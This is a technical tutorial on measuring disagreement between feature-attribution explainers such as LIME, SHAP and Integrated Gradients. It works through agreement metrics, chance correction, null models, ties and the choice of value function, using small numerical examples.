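# Comparing explanation methods across models and datasets: how to measure disagreement and failure

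## What do explainers produce, and what does a comparison of them vary?

An explainer, or post-hoc explanation method, is a procedure that accounts for the output of a trained machine-learning model. The model is a function fitted to data. It takes a list of features, such as a loan applicant's income and savings or the pixels of an image, and returns a prediction, such as the probability that the applicant will repay. The applicant or image whose prediction needs explaining is called the instance. People use explainers because nobody can follow a large neural network, or a vote among hundreds of decision trees, from input to output by hand.

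*Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, divides explanation methods in two ways. Local methods explain single predictions, while global methods describe a model's average behaviour over a dataset. Model-agnostic methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work with any model, while model-specific methods need access to the internals of a particular type of model. LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods are all local. They all return an attribution, which is a list of how much each feature contributed to one prediction, but they compute these numbers in quite different ways.

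### How the explainers compute their numbers

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by the smaller of two features, income and savings, so that $f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, x_2)$. An applicant with income 1 and savings 3 scores 1. An applicant with neither would score 0 and can serve as the reference input, which an explainer compares the prediction against. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the same function and numbers to show two well-founded methods giving different answers.

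*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes altered copies of the instance by switching features off at random. It records the model's prediction for each copy, gives more weight to copies close to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients are the attribution. Here only four copies are possible. The one with both features on scores 1 and the other three score 0. With weights of 1 for the intact copy, ½ for each copy that lacks one feature and ¼ for the empty one, the best fit gives income and savings ⅔ each, with an intercept of −4/9. The fitted value for the real applicant is then 8/9, although the model's score is 1, because LIME looks for a good local approximation and does not force an exact match.

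SHAP does force one. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took over the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. For feature $i$ out of $d$ features it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$, the value function, is the model's output when only the features in $S$ count as known. The formula amounts to adding the features one at a time, noting how much each addition moves the output, and averaging over all possible orders. In the loan example, let unknown features take their reference value of 0. If income comes first, the score stays at min(1, 0) = 0 and income has added nothing. If income comes second, after savings, the score rises from 0 to 1. The average is ½, and by the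 same reasoning savings also gets ½. The two add up to 1, the full difference between the prediction and the reference.

An exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations of the value function, so in practice SHAP is a family of algorithms. KernelSHAP runs the same kind of regression as LIME but with different weights, including infinite weights on the intact copy and the empty copy. In the example, those infinite weights alone change LIME's ⅔ to ½. TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly, but only for models that consist of decision trees.

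Plain gradients are older and take less compute. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, or how much a tiny change in that feature would move the prediction. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed it for every pixel of an image in a single backward pass through the network, then dropped the signs and kept the largest value across the colour channels. For the loan applicant the gradient is (1, 0), since a little more income would raise the score by the same amount and a little more savings would not change it.

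Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains that the product is a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The applicant gets (1 × 1, 0 × 3), which is (1, 0) again. A feature whose value is zero always receives a score of zero. If black pixels have the value 0, the method will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises it.

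Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up slopes along the straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the instance $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Its attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, as Shapley values do. Income is the smaller feature along the whole line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), so it receives all the attribution and the result is (1, 0). In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points replaces the integral.

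SmoothGrad makes noisy copies of the instance, computes the gradient for each and takes the average. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, wanted to remove the speckle from gradient maps of images, which they suspected came from meaningless small-scale variations in the slope. The user sets the amount of noise and the number of copies. On the image network they used, noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range looked best, and more than 50 copies made little visible difference. With mild noise, the loan applicant's result stays at practically (1, 0). Papers define SmoothGrad differently, however. Smilkov and colleagues average signed gradients, so positive and negative slopes can cancel, whereas the survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, uses absolute values, which prevents cancellation.

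We now have three different explanations for the same applicant and model, (⅔, ⅔), (½, ½) and (1, 0), and the differences are not due to programming errors. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that preferring their own method to the Shapley split in this example seems "somewhat subjective".

Some explainers do not return a list of numbers. An anchor (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018, *Anchors*) is an if-then rule that almost always fixes the prediction, whatever the other features are. For example, a sentence containing "not" and "bad" gets a positive rating at least 95 per cent of the time. A counterfactual explanation lists which features would have to change to produce a desired prediction (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*). Neither output has a number for every feature, so a study that compares either with SHAP values must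 first convert one into the form of the other.

### The factors in a study

A comparative study can vary six things: the dataset, the model family (linear models, tree ensembles, neural networks), the training seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training), the explainer, the explainer's own settings and seed, and the instance. How to interpret a difference between two explanations depends on which of these changed.

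| What changes | What stays fixed | Where a difference can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer | Dataset, trained model, instance | The explainers' definitions, settings and sampling noise |
| Explainer's settings or seed | Dataset, trained model, explainer, instance | The setting, or sampling noise |
| Training seed | Dataset, model family, explainer with its settings and seed, instance | Chance in training |
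| Model family | Dataset, explainer with its settings and seed, instance | The kind of function learned, plus chance in training |
| Instance | Dataset, trained model, explainer with its settings | The model's treatment of different inputs, plus sampling noise |
| Dataset | Model family, explainer | Nearly everything, since the trained model and the instances change too |

Clean designs change one factor at a time. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) first retrains the model under new seeds with the explainer fixed, then reruns the explainer under new seeds on a single trained model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) varies the type of model and finds that attributions for different implementations of boosted trees resemble each other more than any of them resembles the attributions for logistic regression. This differs from a disagreement between LIME and SHAP on the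 same model, because two models that use the features differently can have different explanations that may both be right.

The rows are easy to mix up because the resulting numbers look alike. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports rank correlations, which run from 1 for identical orderings of the features to −1 for reversed ones. LIME and SHAP on the same neural network had a correlation of −0.137 on one dataset. On another dataset, a variant of LIME on a neural network and ordinary LIME on a random forest had a correlation of −0.239. Only the first figure isolates disagreement between explainers. The second comparison changed both the explainer and the model, so we can't tell from the correlation alone how much each contributed to the disagreement.

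Explainers' settings need the same care. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) increased each explainer's sample size until the attributions changed little. For LIME, they used 3,000 altered copies per instance on their two tabular datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by seven features, which have only 2⁷ = 128 subsets, so KernelSHAP could cover them all and return exact Shapley values. The other, German Credit, has twenty features and over a million subsets, of which KernelSHAP sampled 3,000. KernelSHAP's results therefore had sampling noise on German Credit but not on COMPAS.

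Some explainers cannot be used on some models. Gradient methods do not work on ordinary tree ensembles, because the output of a tree ensemble moves in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the steps. Krishna and colleagues trained four models on each tabular dataset and used six explainers, four of which were gradient methods. If a cell is one combination of dataset, trained model and explainer, this would make 24 cells per dataset, but they could fill only 16. They ran all six explainers on the logistic regression and the neural network, but only LIME and KernelSHAP on the random forest and the boosted trees.

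The loss is greater when counted in pairs of explainers. A model with all six explainers gives 15 pairs, but each tree model, with two, gives only one, so the four models give 32 pairs instead of 60. Krishna and colleagues' observation that the two tree models show similar levels of disagreement is therefore based only on comparing LIME with KernelSHAP. Averages over models are also affected, because LIME's covers four models and Integrated Gradients' covers two, so a ranking of the two averages partly reflects differences between the models.

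Even when every explainer has been run on every model and dataset, some pairs of explainers may not be comparable. Krishna and colleagues ran six explainers on the same image network, but LIME and KernelSHAP scored patches, while the four gradient methods scored single pixels. They therefore compared explainers only within each group, which covers 7 of the 15 possible pairs.

### Agreement, faithfulness and truth about the world

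A study needs only the outputs of two explainers to compute whether they agree. Whether either is right about the model is a separate question of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. Comparing explainers cannot decide whether the model is right about the world. *Methods Overview* pictures the world, data, model and explanation as layers, with the world at the bottom, then the data people collect from it, then the model that learns from the data, and the explanation on top.

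It is easy to construct a case where explainers agree without being faithful to the model. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature model whose output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the plain gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. The two explainers agree, yet the whole output of 1 is due to $x$. The gradient is correct about tiny changes in $x$, which would not affect the output. But gradient times input estimates the effect of setting $x$ to zero, which would actually lower the output by 1. Integrated Gradients, with 0 as the reference, gives 1.

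Explainers can also agree because they share parts. In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, Integrated Gradients correlated above 0.91 with DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a reference input back through a neural network. Both ran on the same network with the same rule for choosing the reference, so the paper does not treat the high correlation as an independent check of correctness. Disagreement does not prove that an explainer is wrong either, as the loan applicant's (½, ½) and (1, 0) show.

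An explanation can describe a model accurately even when the model is wrong about the world, as an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. LIME's explanation of a husky misclassified as a wolf highlighted the snow, correctly showing what the classifier had relied on. Of 27 graduate students with machine-learning training, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing explanations and 3 did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

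The experimenters knew what a correct explanation would look like because they had built the fault in, but usually nobody knows this. If an explainer highlights snow when applied to an unfamiliar model, either the model relies on snow or the explainer is wrong, and Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not think of an empirical test that distinguished the two. They mention one popular test that measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box drawn around the object in a photograph. If the model uses the background, a faithful explanation will score badly on this test.

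People also judge explanations by their own beliefs about what should matter. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for a neural network trained on COMPAS, and asked which they would rely on. One of the main reasons, at 32 per cent, was that an explanation fitted the participant's intuition better, for instance because prior offences ought to matter. Such intuitions are about defendants and may not match what the network learned.

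## How is disagreement between two explanations measured?

LIME gave the loan applicant (⅔, ⅔) and SHAP gave (½, ½). The numbers differ, but both explanations give income and savings equal weight. Whether the two disagree depends on what people take from an explanation. Krishna and colleagues studied this by interviewing 25 data scientists who used LIME, SHAP or gradient methods in their daily work at technology or financial companies in the United States. Twenty-two almost always ran several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them conflict.

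Twenty-one participants considered two explanations to disagree when their top features differed, and they typically looked at the top 5 to 10. Nineteen named a difference in sign, where a feature raises the prediction according to one explanation and lowers it according to the other. Eighteen named a different order among the top features, and 16 named a different relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision.

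Twenty-four of the 25 would not compare the attribution values themselves. LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP's values must add up to a fixed total, so the two lists are on different scales. Dividing each list by its own total would make the loan applicant's two explanations identical, but a coefficient and a Shapley value would still be different quantities.

### The six metrics that came out of the interviews

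Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six agreement metrics, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) later took over all six. Let $T_a$ be the $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions in explanation $a$, and let $r_a(s)$ and $\sigma_a(s)$ be the rank and the sign of feature $s$. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

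$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}.$$

Three stricter versions count only the common features that also match in sign, in rank, or in both:

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{|\{s \in T_a \cap T_b : \sigma_a(s) = \sigma_b(s)\}|}{k},$$

$$\text{rank agreement} = \frac{|\{s \in T_a \cap T_b : r_a(s) = r_b(s)\}|}{k},$$

$$\text{signed rank agreement} = \frac{|\{s \in T_a \cap T_b : \sigma_a(s) = \sigma_b(s),\ r_a(s) = r_b(s)\}|}{k}.$$

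The last two metrics work on any set of $n$ features that the user cares about, which may be all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_s \bigl(r_a(s) - r_b(s)\bigr)^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

and pairwise rank agreement is the share of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

Suppose explainer 1 gives seven features, A to G, the attributions 0.30, −0.28, 0.10, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. Explainer 2 gives A 0.28, B −0.30 and C −0.10, and gives the other four the same values as explainer 1. A and B have swapped places in the ranking by absolute value, and C has changed sign.

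At $k = 3$, both explanations have the same top features, so feature agreement is 1. Of these features, only A and B have the same sign in both explanations, so sign agreement is 2/3. Only C has the same rank in both, so rank agreement is 1/3, but its sign differs, so signed rank agreement is 0. Over all seven features, two ranks differ by one place each, and the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2)/(7 × 48) ≈ 0.96. One of the 21 feature pairs is ordered differently, so pairwise rank agreement is 20/21 ≈ 0.95. The rank correlation alone would suggest that the explanations are nearly identical, even though their signed rank agreement is 0, the lowest possible value.

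Small shifts in ranking can sharply lower rank agreement. If an explainer moved G to the top and pushed the other six features down one place, no feature would keep its position and rank agreement would be 0, although two of the top three features would be the same. Rank correlation misses changes of sign when features are ranked by absolute attribution, as they were for the 0.96. Ranking by signed value moves C, whose sign changed, from second place to sixth and lowers the correlation to 0.64. Krishna and colleagues' formula allows either ranking, so a study needs to state which one it used.

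The sign metrics also require both explainers to explain the same output, because an explanation of the probability of repayment has the opposite signs to an explanation of the probability of default. Sarpong and Commey therefore begin their protocol for investigating a disagreement by checking that both methods use the same output and the same units as features.

### Overlap measures and distances

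Many studies replace feature agreement with the Jaccard similarity, $|T_a \cap T_b| / |T_a \cup T_b|$, or with the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. Two top-three sets that share two features have a feature agreement of 0.67 and a Jaccard similarity of 2/4 = 0.5. For a fixed $k$, each measure can be calculated from the other, so the choice matters only when someone averages scores or compares them across papers.

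Neither measure considers the order of features within the top $k$. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) therefore also uses average overlap, which is the fraction of features two explanations share in their top 1, top 2, and so on up to top $k$, averaged over these lists. In the example, the explainers have different top features but share the same top 2 and top 3, so the average overlap is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3.

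Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, gives these fractions declining weights. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed it for lists such as search results, which may be incomplete and have only some members in common. If $A_\ell$ is the shared fraction of the first $\ell$ features,

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{\infty} p^{\ell-1} A_\ell .$$

When both explainers rank the same $d$ features, $A_\ell$ equals 1 from depth $d$ onwards. The persistence parameter $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and a small value puts most of the weight at the top of the ranking. Swapping the first two features lowers RBO by exactly $1-p$, so the worked example scores 0.5 with $p = 0.5$ and 0.9 with $p = 0.9$. An RBO value is hard to interpret unless the study reports $p$.

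Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between attributions. It uses the raw values, which most of the interviewed data scientists rejected. In the example, the distance is 0.20, and nearly all of it comes from C. If explainer 2 had instead doubled all of explainer 1's numbers, the distance would be 0.43, even though every rank and sign would match. Euclidean distance makes sense when both lists are on the same scale, such as when one explainer runs twice on one model.

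### What random rankings would score

Whether an agreement of 0.7 is high depends on what two unrelated rankings would score. If two rankings of $d$ features are random, each feature in the first top $k$ has probability $k/d$ of being in the second top $k$, so the expected number in common is $k^2/d$ and the expected feature agreement is $k/d$. The rankings have the same feature at any given position with probability $1/d$, so expected rank agreement is $1/d$ for every $k$. If the signs were also independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the expected values of the two signed versions would be half as large.

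Two random rankings of $d$ features are expected to share a fraction $\ell/d$ of their top $\ell$ features. With $p = 1 - 1/d$, which spreads the weight over the full ranking, their expected RBO is $1 - (1-1/d)^d$. This is 0.66 for seven features and approaches 0.63 as the number of features grows, so random rankings can look fairly similar.

| Metric | Worked example | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|
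| Feature agreement, $k = 3$ | 1 | 0.43 |
| Sign agreement, $k = 3$ | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Rank agreement, $k = 3$ | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Signed rank agreement, $k = 3$ | 0 | 0.07 |
| Jaccard similarity, $k = 3$ | 1 | 0.30 |
| Rank correlation | 0.96 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| RBO, $p = 6/7$ | 0.86 | 0.66 |

Chance raises feature agreement most when $k$, the number of top features compared, is close to $d$, the total number of features. For the seven features of COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues used $k = 5$. Two sets of five features out of seven must share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random rankings average 5/7 ≈ 0.71. They score 0.6 with probability 10/21, 0.8 with probability 10/21, and 1 with probability 1/21. On German Credit, which has twenty features, the same $k$ gives a minimum of 0 and a chance average of 0.25. A score of 0.8 would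 therefore be strong evidence of agreement on German Credit but hardly any on COMPAS.

The rank agreement expected by chance also falls, from 0.14 on COMPAS to 0.05 on German Credit. Krishna and colleagues found lower rank agreement on German Credit and suggested its larger number of features as a possible reason, but even random rankings would produce part of such a gap.

The remedy comes from research on feature selection, where the question is whether an algorithm picks the same features each time it runs. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, subtracts the expected overlap from the observed overlap and divides by the largest possible value of that difference. For sets of equal size this gives

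$$\frac{|T_a \cap T_b| - k^2/d}{k - k^2/d} = \frac{d\,|T_a \cap T_b| - k^2}{k(d-k)},$$

which is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones. A raw feature agreement of 0.8 at $k = 5$ becomes 0.30 with seven features and 0.73 with twenty. The same correction works for rank agreement, with $1/d$ as the expected value, and turns the worked example's 1/3 into 0.22. It does not equalise the lowest possible scores. With five features out of ten the minimum is −1, while with five out of seven it is −0.4.

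*On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) checks 15 published stability measures against five desirable properties, including correction for chance, and finds none that has all five. Jaccard similarity lacks only the correction for chance. Kuncheva's index fails because it requires all feature sets to be the same size. The paper's own measure handles sets of different sizes, equals Kuncheva's index when the sizes match, and comes with confidence intervals. These intervals assume that the sets are independent draws from one procedure. Repeated runs of one explainer can meet that assumption, but a comparison of LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients does not, because those methods are chosen rather than randomly sampled.

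### Null models with a shared ranking

Complete randomness is a low bar. Two runs of one explainer on one model ought to resemble each other, so it means little that they beat random rankings. Hwang and colleagues, in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compare their reruns with a different null model, meaning an artificial process that generates explanations with a known amount of noise. For rankings they use the Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking $\pi_0$ and gives every other ranking $\pi$ the probability

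$$P(\pi) = \frac{q^{\,m(\pi,\pi_0)}}{Z},$$

where $m$ is the number of pairs of features that the two rankings put in opposite orders and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With $q = 0.4$, a ranking with one reversed pair is 0.4 times as likely as the central one, and a ranking with two reversed pairs 0.16 times as likely. At $q = 1$ all rankings would be equally likely.

Hwang and colleagues draw two rankings around the same centre, compute the Jaccard or RBO distance between them, and average over 20,000 draws. They do this for $q$ = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The three averages span a reference band, and they count two explanations as differing when the distance between them is above the band's lower end, $\tau$.

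For Euclidean distance they use a Dirichlet model, which divides a fixed total $T$ at random among the features. On average, a leading group of $r$ features receives a share $\rho$ of the total, and a larger concentration $\kappa$ keeps the draws closer to that average. Let $\mu_s$ be the average share of feature $s$, which is $\rho/r$ inside the leading group and $(1-\rho)/(d-r)$ outside it. The expected squared distance between two draws is then

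$$2T^2 \cdot \frac{1 - \sum_s \mu_s^2}{1+\kappa}.$$

They set $T = 0.4$ and set $r$ to a third of the number of features, rounded down. They vary $\rho$ from 0.6 to 0.8 and $\kappa$ from 5 to 15. With eight features, the square root of this expression ranges from about 0.12 to 0.21.

Passing the threshold means that two explanations are further apart than a chosen amount of noise would typically put them. It does not establish statistical significance or practical harm, and Hwang and colleagues say that the bands are not confidence intervals. They chose $q \approx 0.4$, $\rho \approx 0.7$ and $\kappa \approx 10$ because these values roughly matched the variability they had observed. A reference fitted to the data can show which metric or dataset stands out, but it is not independent evidence that the overall variability is too high.

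Explanations can also stay below the threshold when they are unstable. The Dirichlet total is 0.4 for every instance. If an instance's absolute attributions add up to 0.05, two such explanations can be at most 0.1 apart, which is below the threshold for eight features no matter how much the ranking changes. This matters when interpreting the paper's contrast between Euclidean distances, which almost never exceeded their threshold, and top-three sets, which often did.

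For top-three sets, the null model makes no difference to the count. The Jaccard distance can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, depending on how many of the three features change. On German Credit the threshold was 0.298, below the 0.5 produced by the smallest possible change. Hwang and colleagues point out that any change in the set therefore exceeds the threshold.

*Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, 2024) shows that with a fixed $q$, sampled rankings move closer to the central one as the list grows. By its formula, $q = 0.4$ reverses about 14 per cent of pairs with 8 features but under 8 per cent with 16, the smallest and largest numbers of features in Hwang and colleagues' four main datasets. The top of the list is hardly affected, since the first feature keeps its place with a probability of about 0.6 in both cases. The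 number of features therefore affects measures of the whole ranking, such as RBO with $p = 1 - 1/d$, more than top-three sets. The paper recommends fixing the expected share of reversed pairs and calculating $q$ from it for each number of features.

### Averages and exceedance rates

Most studies average an agreement metric over many instances, which can hide large differences on individual instances. Suppose the mean Jaccard distance between two explanations' top-three feature sets is 0.1 across 100 applicants. The sets could differ by one feature for 20 applicants and match for the other 80. They could also have no features in common for 10 applicants and match for the other 90, which is more serious for the people affected.

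A small standard error means that the mean is estimated precisely, but explainers can still disagree on individual instances. On the COMPAS neural network, Krishna and colleagues' averages had standard errors of at most 0.009, yet 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations on several instances.

Hwang and colleagues report an exceedance rate, the percentage of comparisons whose distance is above $\tau$. They run the explainer five times on each instance, which gives ten pairs of runs, and apply the threshold to every pair before averaging. The rate shows how often two runs differ by more than the threshold, but it doesn't show how far above it they are. In the example of the 100 applicants, the rate would be 20 per cent in the milder case and 10 per cent in the more serious one. For top-three sets, a study can report how often each of the four possible distances occurs.

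Each run appears in four of the ten pairs, so the pairs are not independent. For single instances, Hwang and colleagues also compute the probability that the Mallows model would produce an average distance over ten such pairs at least as large as the one observed. This probability was 0.68 for the median German Credit applicant and 0.002 for an applicant whose top features kept changing.

### Ties and near-ties

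A ranking of features is well defined only if no two have the same attribution, but ties at zero are common with gradient times input and with explainers that set all but a few attributions to zero. With ten features, A to J, suppose one explainer gives a non-zero value only to A and another only to B. If the software breaks ties alphabetically, their top three features are A, B, C and B, A, C. Feature agreement is then 1, the maximum, even though the two explanations share no non-zero feature.

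Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found this inflation in comparisons of search engines that broke ties by document number. Breaking ties at random removes the bias but adds noise. They recommend choosing a method based on what a tie means. If tied items really share a rank, the measure should treat them as equal. If their order is unknown, the measure should average over all possible ways of breaking the ties when one ranking serves as the reference, and also correct for the lost information when neither does. Averaging gives the two explainers above a feature agreement of 0.28, just below the chance level of 0.3.

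Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, is the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Its variant τ-b corrects for ties. *MCIR* (2026) uses τ-b to compare rankings before and after adding noisy copies of a feature to the data. Pairwise rank agreement has no such correction. Its formula gives a pair a 1 if the first feature is more important and a 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as though the second feature were more important. Whether a tie agrees with another explainer's order therefore depends on which feature comes first in the dataset.

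Near-ties are also a problem for rank metrics, which ignore the size of the difference between scores. In the worked example, A and B swapped places because of a difference of 0.02, and a difference of 0.2 would have counted the same. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) treats each attribution as a distribution instead of a single number and measures how well the distributions of each pair of features separate. It uses these measurements to find the longest list of top features whose order is reliable. Comparing explainers only down to that depth would keep unreliable orderings from counting as disagreement.

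When two features are nearly identical, such as income before and after tax, two explainers may each pick a different one. Feature agreement counts this as a complete mismatch. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) describes overlap measures that account for correlation between features, and versions that also correct for chance.

### Choosing k and the units of comparison

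A fixed $k$ works poorly when inputs differ in length. For news texts, Krishna and colleagues used $k = 11$, a quarter of the average length. In a text of 15 words, any two sets of 11 share at least 7 words, so feature agreement is always at least 7/11 (about 0.64), and two random sets would average 0.73. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) criticises this choice because agreement generally rises as $k$ approaches the length of the sentence.

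Kamp and colleagues set $k$ separately for each explainer and sentence, by counting the words whose attribution is higher than that of both neighbours and above the sentence's average. On a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, $k$ averaged 4.5 words for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while human annotators had marked about 4. Agreement for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input was higher than with small fixed values of $k$, but not higher than with fixed values above 5. Because the sets can differ in size, Kuncheva's formula doesn't apply, and the correction for chance has to use Nogueira and colleagues' version. Kamp and colleagues' own score, agreement@k, can compare any number of explainers at once, but two explainers with no word in common still score ½ rather than 0.

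The units being compared matter as much as $k$. If two explainers highlight neighbouring pixels of the same dog, a pixel-by-pixel comparison records no overlap. Krishna and colleagues judged the top-$k$ metrics meaningless for single pixels and applied them only to LIME and KernelSHAP, which score image regions. They found much higher agreement between these two than among gradient methods on pixels, and suggested that the units might be responsible. But the explainers differed as well as the units, so either could account for the higher agreement.

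Text gives a cleaner comparison because the same explanations can be scored by word or by phrase. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) includes a sentence pair in which no two explainers chose the same four words, but most highlighted some part of each verb phrase. Across the paper's data, differences between words largely evened out when phrases were compared. The paper counts a phrase as chosen if it contains one of the explainer's top words. It avoids adding up scores within phrases because explainers favour different kinds of words. Comparing phrases also raises the overlap expected by chance. The sentence pairs averaged 24.4 words or 15.3 phrases, so two random choices of four units would be expected to overlap by 16 per cent for words and 26 per cent for phrases.

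### Which metric suits which use

If a bank gives rejected applicants a short list of reasons, the metric should compare the lists that applicants would see. Feature agreement, with $k$ set to the number of reasons shown and a correction for chance, measures how closely those reasons match the ones another explainer would give. The comparison should also include sign agreement, because a reason that changes direction leads to opposite advice. If the list is in order of importance, RBO or average overlap is usually better than rank agreement, which drops to zero when every feature moves down one place.

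Someone who only wants to know whether salary outweighs credit score can use pairwise rank agreement on those two features. A developer looking for features the model does not use needs the whole ranking, and Kendall's τ-b suits that best because it adjusts for ties, and unused features tend to tie at zero. For reruns of one explainer on one model, Euclidean distance is a fair measure of how much the values change, provided a top-$k$ metric accompanies it. Comparisons across datasets with different numbers of features need chance-corrected scores. Comparisons on images or text should first map every explainer's output to the same regions or phrases.

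## When are two explainers answering the same question?

Many reported disagreements between explainers are comparisons of different quantities. This is easiest to see with models simple enough to work out by hand.

Suppose $f(a, b) = 3a + 0.5b$ and the instance has $a = 0.1$ and $b = 4$. The gradient is (3, 0.5), which ranks $a$ first. Relative to a reference input of zero, $a$ contributes 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and $b$ contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2, which ranks $b$ first. The rankings are opposite, but both are correct. Raising $a$ by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the output, while raising $b$ by 0.1 adds only 0.05, so the gradient suits someone looking for the most effective small change. Setting $b$ to zero would reduce the output from 2.3 to 0.3, so the contributions suit someone asking where the output came from.

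The gradient also depends on units. If the data recorded $a$ in tenths, its value would be 1 and its slope 0.3, and the gradient would rank $b$ first, as the contributions do. The contributions would still be 0.3 and 2. Common explainers also differ in whether they return gradients or contributions. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that on linear models, plain gradients and SmoothGrad return the weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients return each weight multiplied by the feature's value.

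Two explanations can differ even when both are Shapley values. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so the model ignores $x_2$, and let both features equal 1 for the instance. The features are standardised to mean 0 and follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.8. An interventional (or marginal) value function fills in unknown features from the data without regard to the known ones. A conditional value function fills them in from cases that match the known features, so knowing that $x_2 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_1$ from 0 to 0.8.

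| Known features | Interventional $v(S)$ | Conditional $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the interventional function, $x_1$ adds 1 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is 1 and $x_2$'s is 0. With the conditional function, $x_1$ adds 1 if it comes first but only 0.2 if it comes after $x_2$, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.6. The other 0.4 goes to $x_2$.

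A developer who wants to know which inputs the model uses should prefer (1, 0), because changing $x_2$ never changes the output. The 0.4 is informative for an auditor who wants to know whether a score tracks a protected attribute that the model does not receive directly. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object that some versions credit features the model never references, and argue that the proof that the Shapley value is unique loses its force when there are so many ways to apply it.

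### The choices that define an attribution

An attribution depends on several choices, including the value function. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations but used marginal ones in their experiments, as the most common implementation still does. TreeSHAP offers both an interventional version and one that approximates conditional expectations from the splits in the trees. Naming SHAP as the method therefore doesn't specify the value function.

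The output being explained matters too. Classifiers often add up evidence as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, and then convert the total to a probability. Suppose the log-odds start at −3 and three features add 6, 2 and −2.1. Those are also their Shapley values on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, the Shapley values are about 0.84, 0.17 and −0.11. By absolute size, the third feature ranks above the second on the log-odds scale but below it on the probability scale. The curve from log-odds to probability is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so a feature's effect on the probability depends on what the other features have already added.

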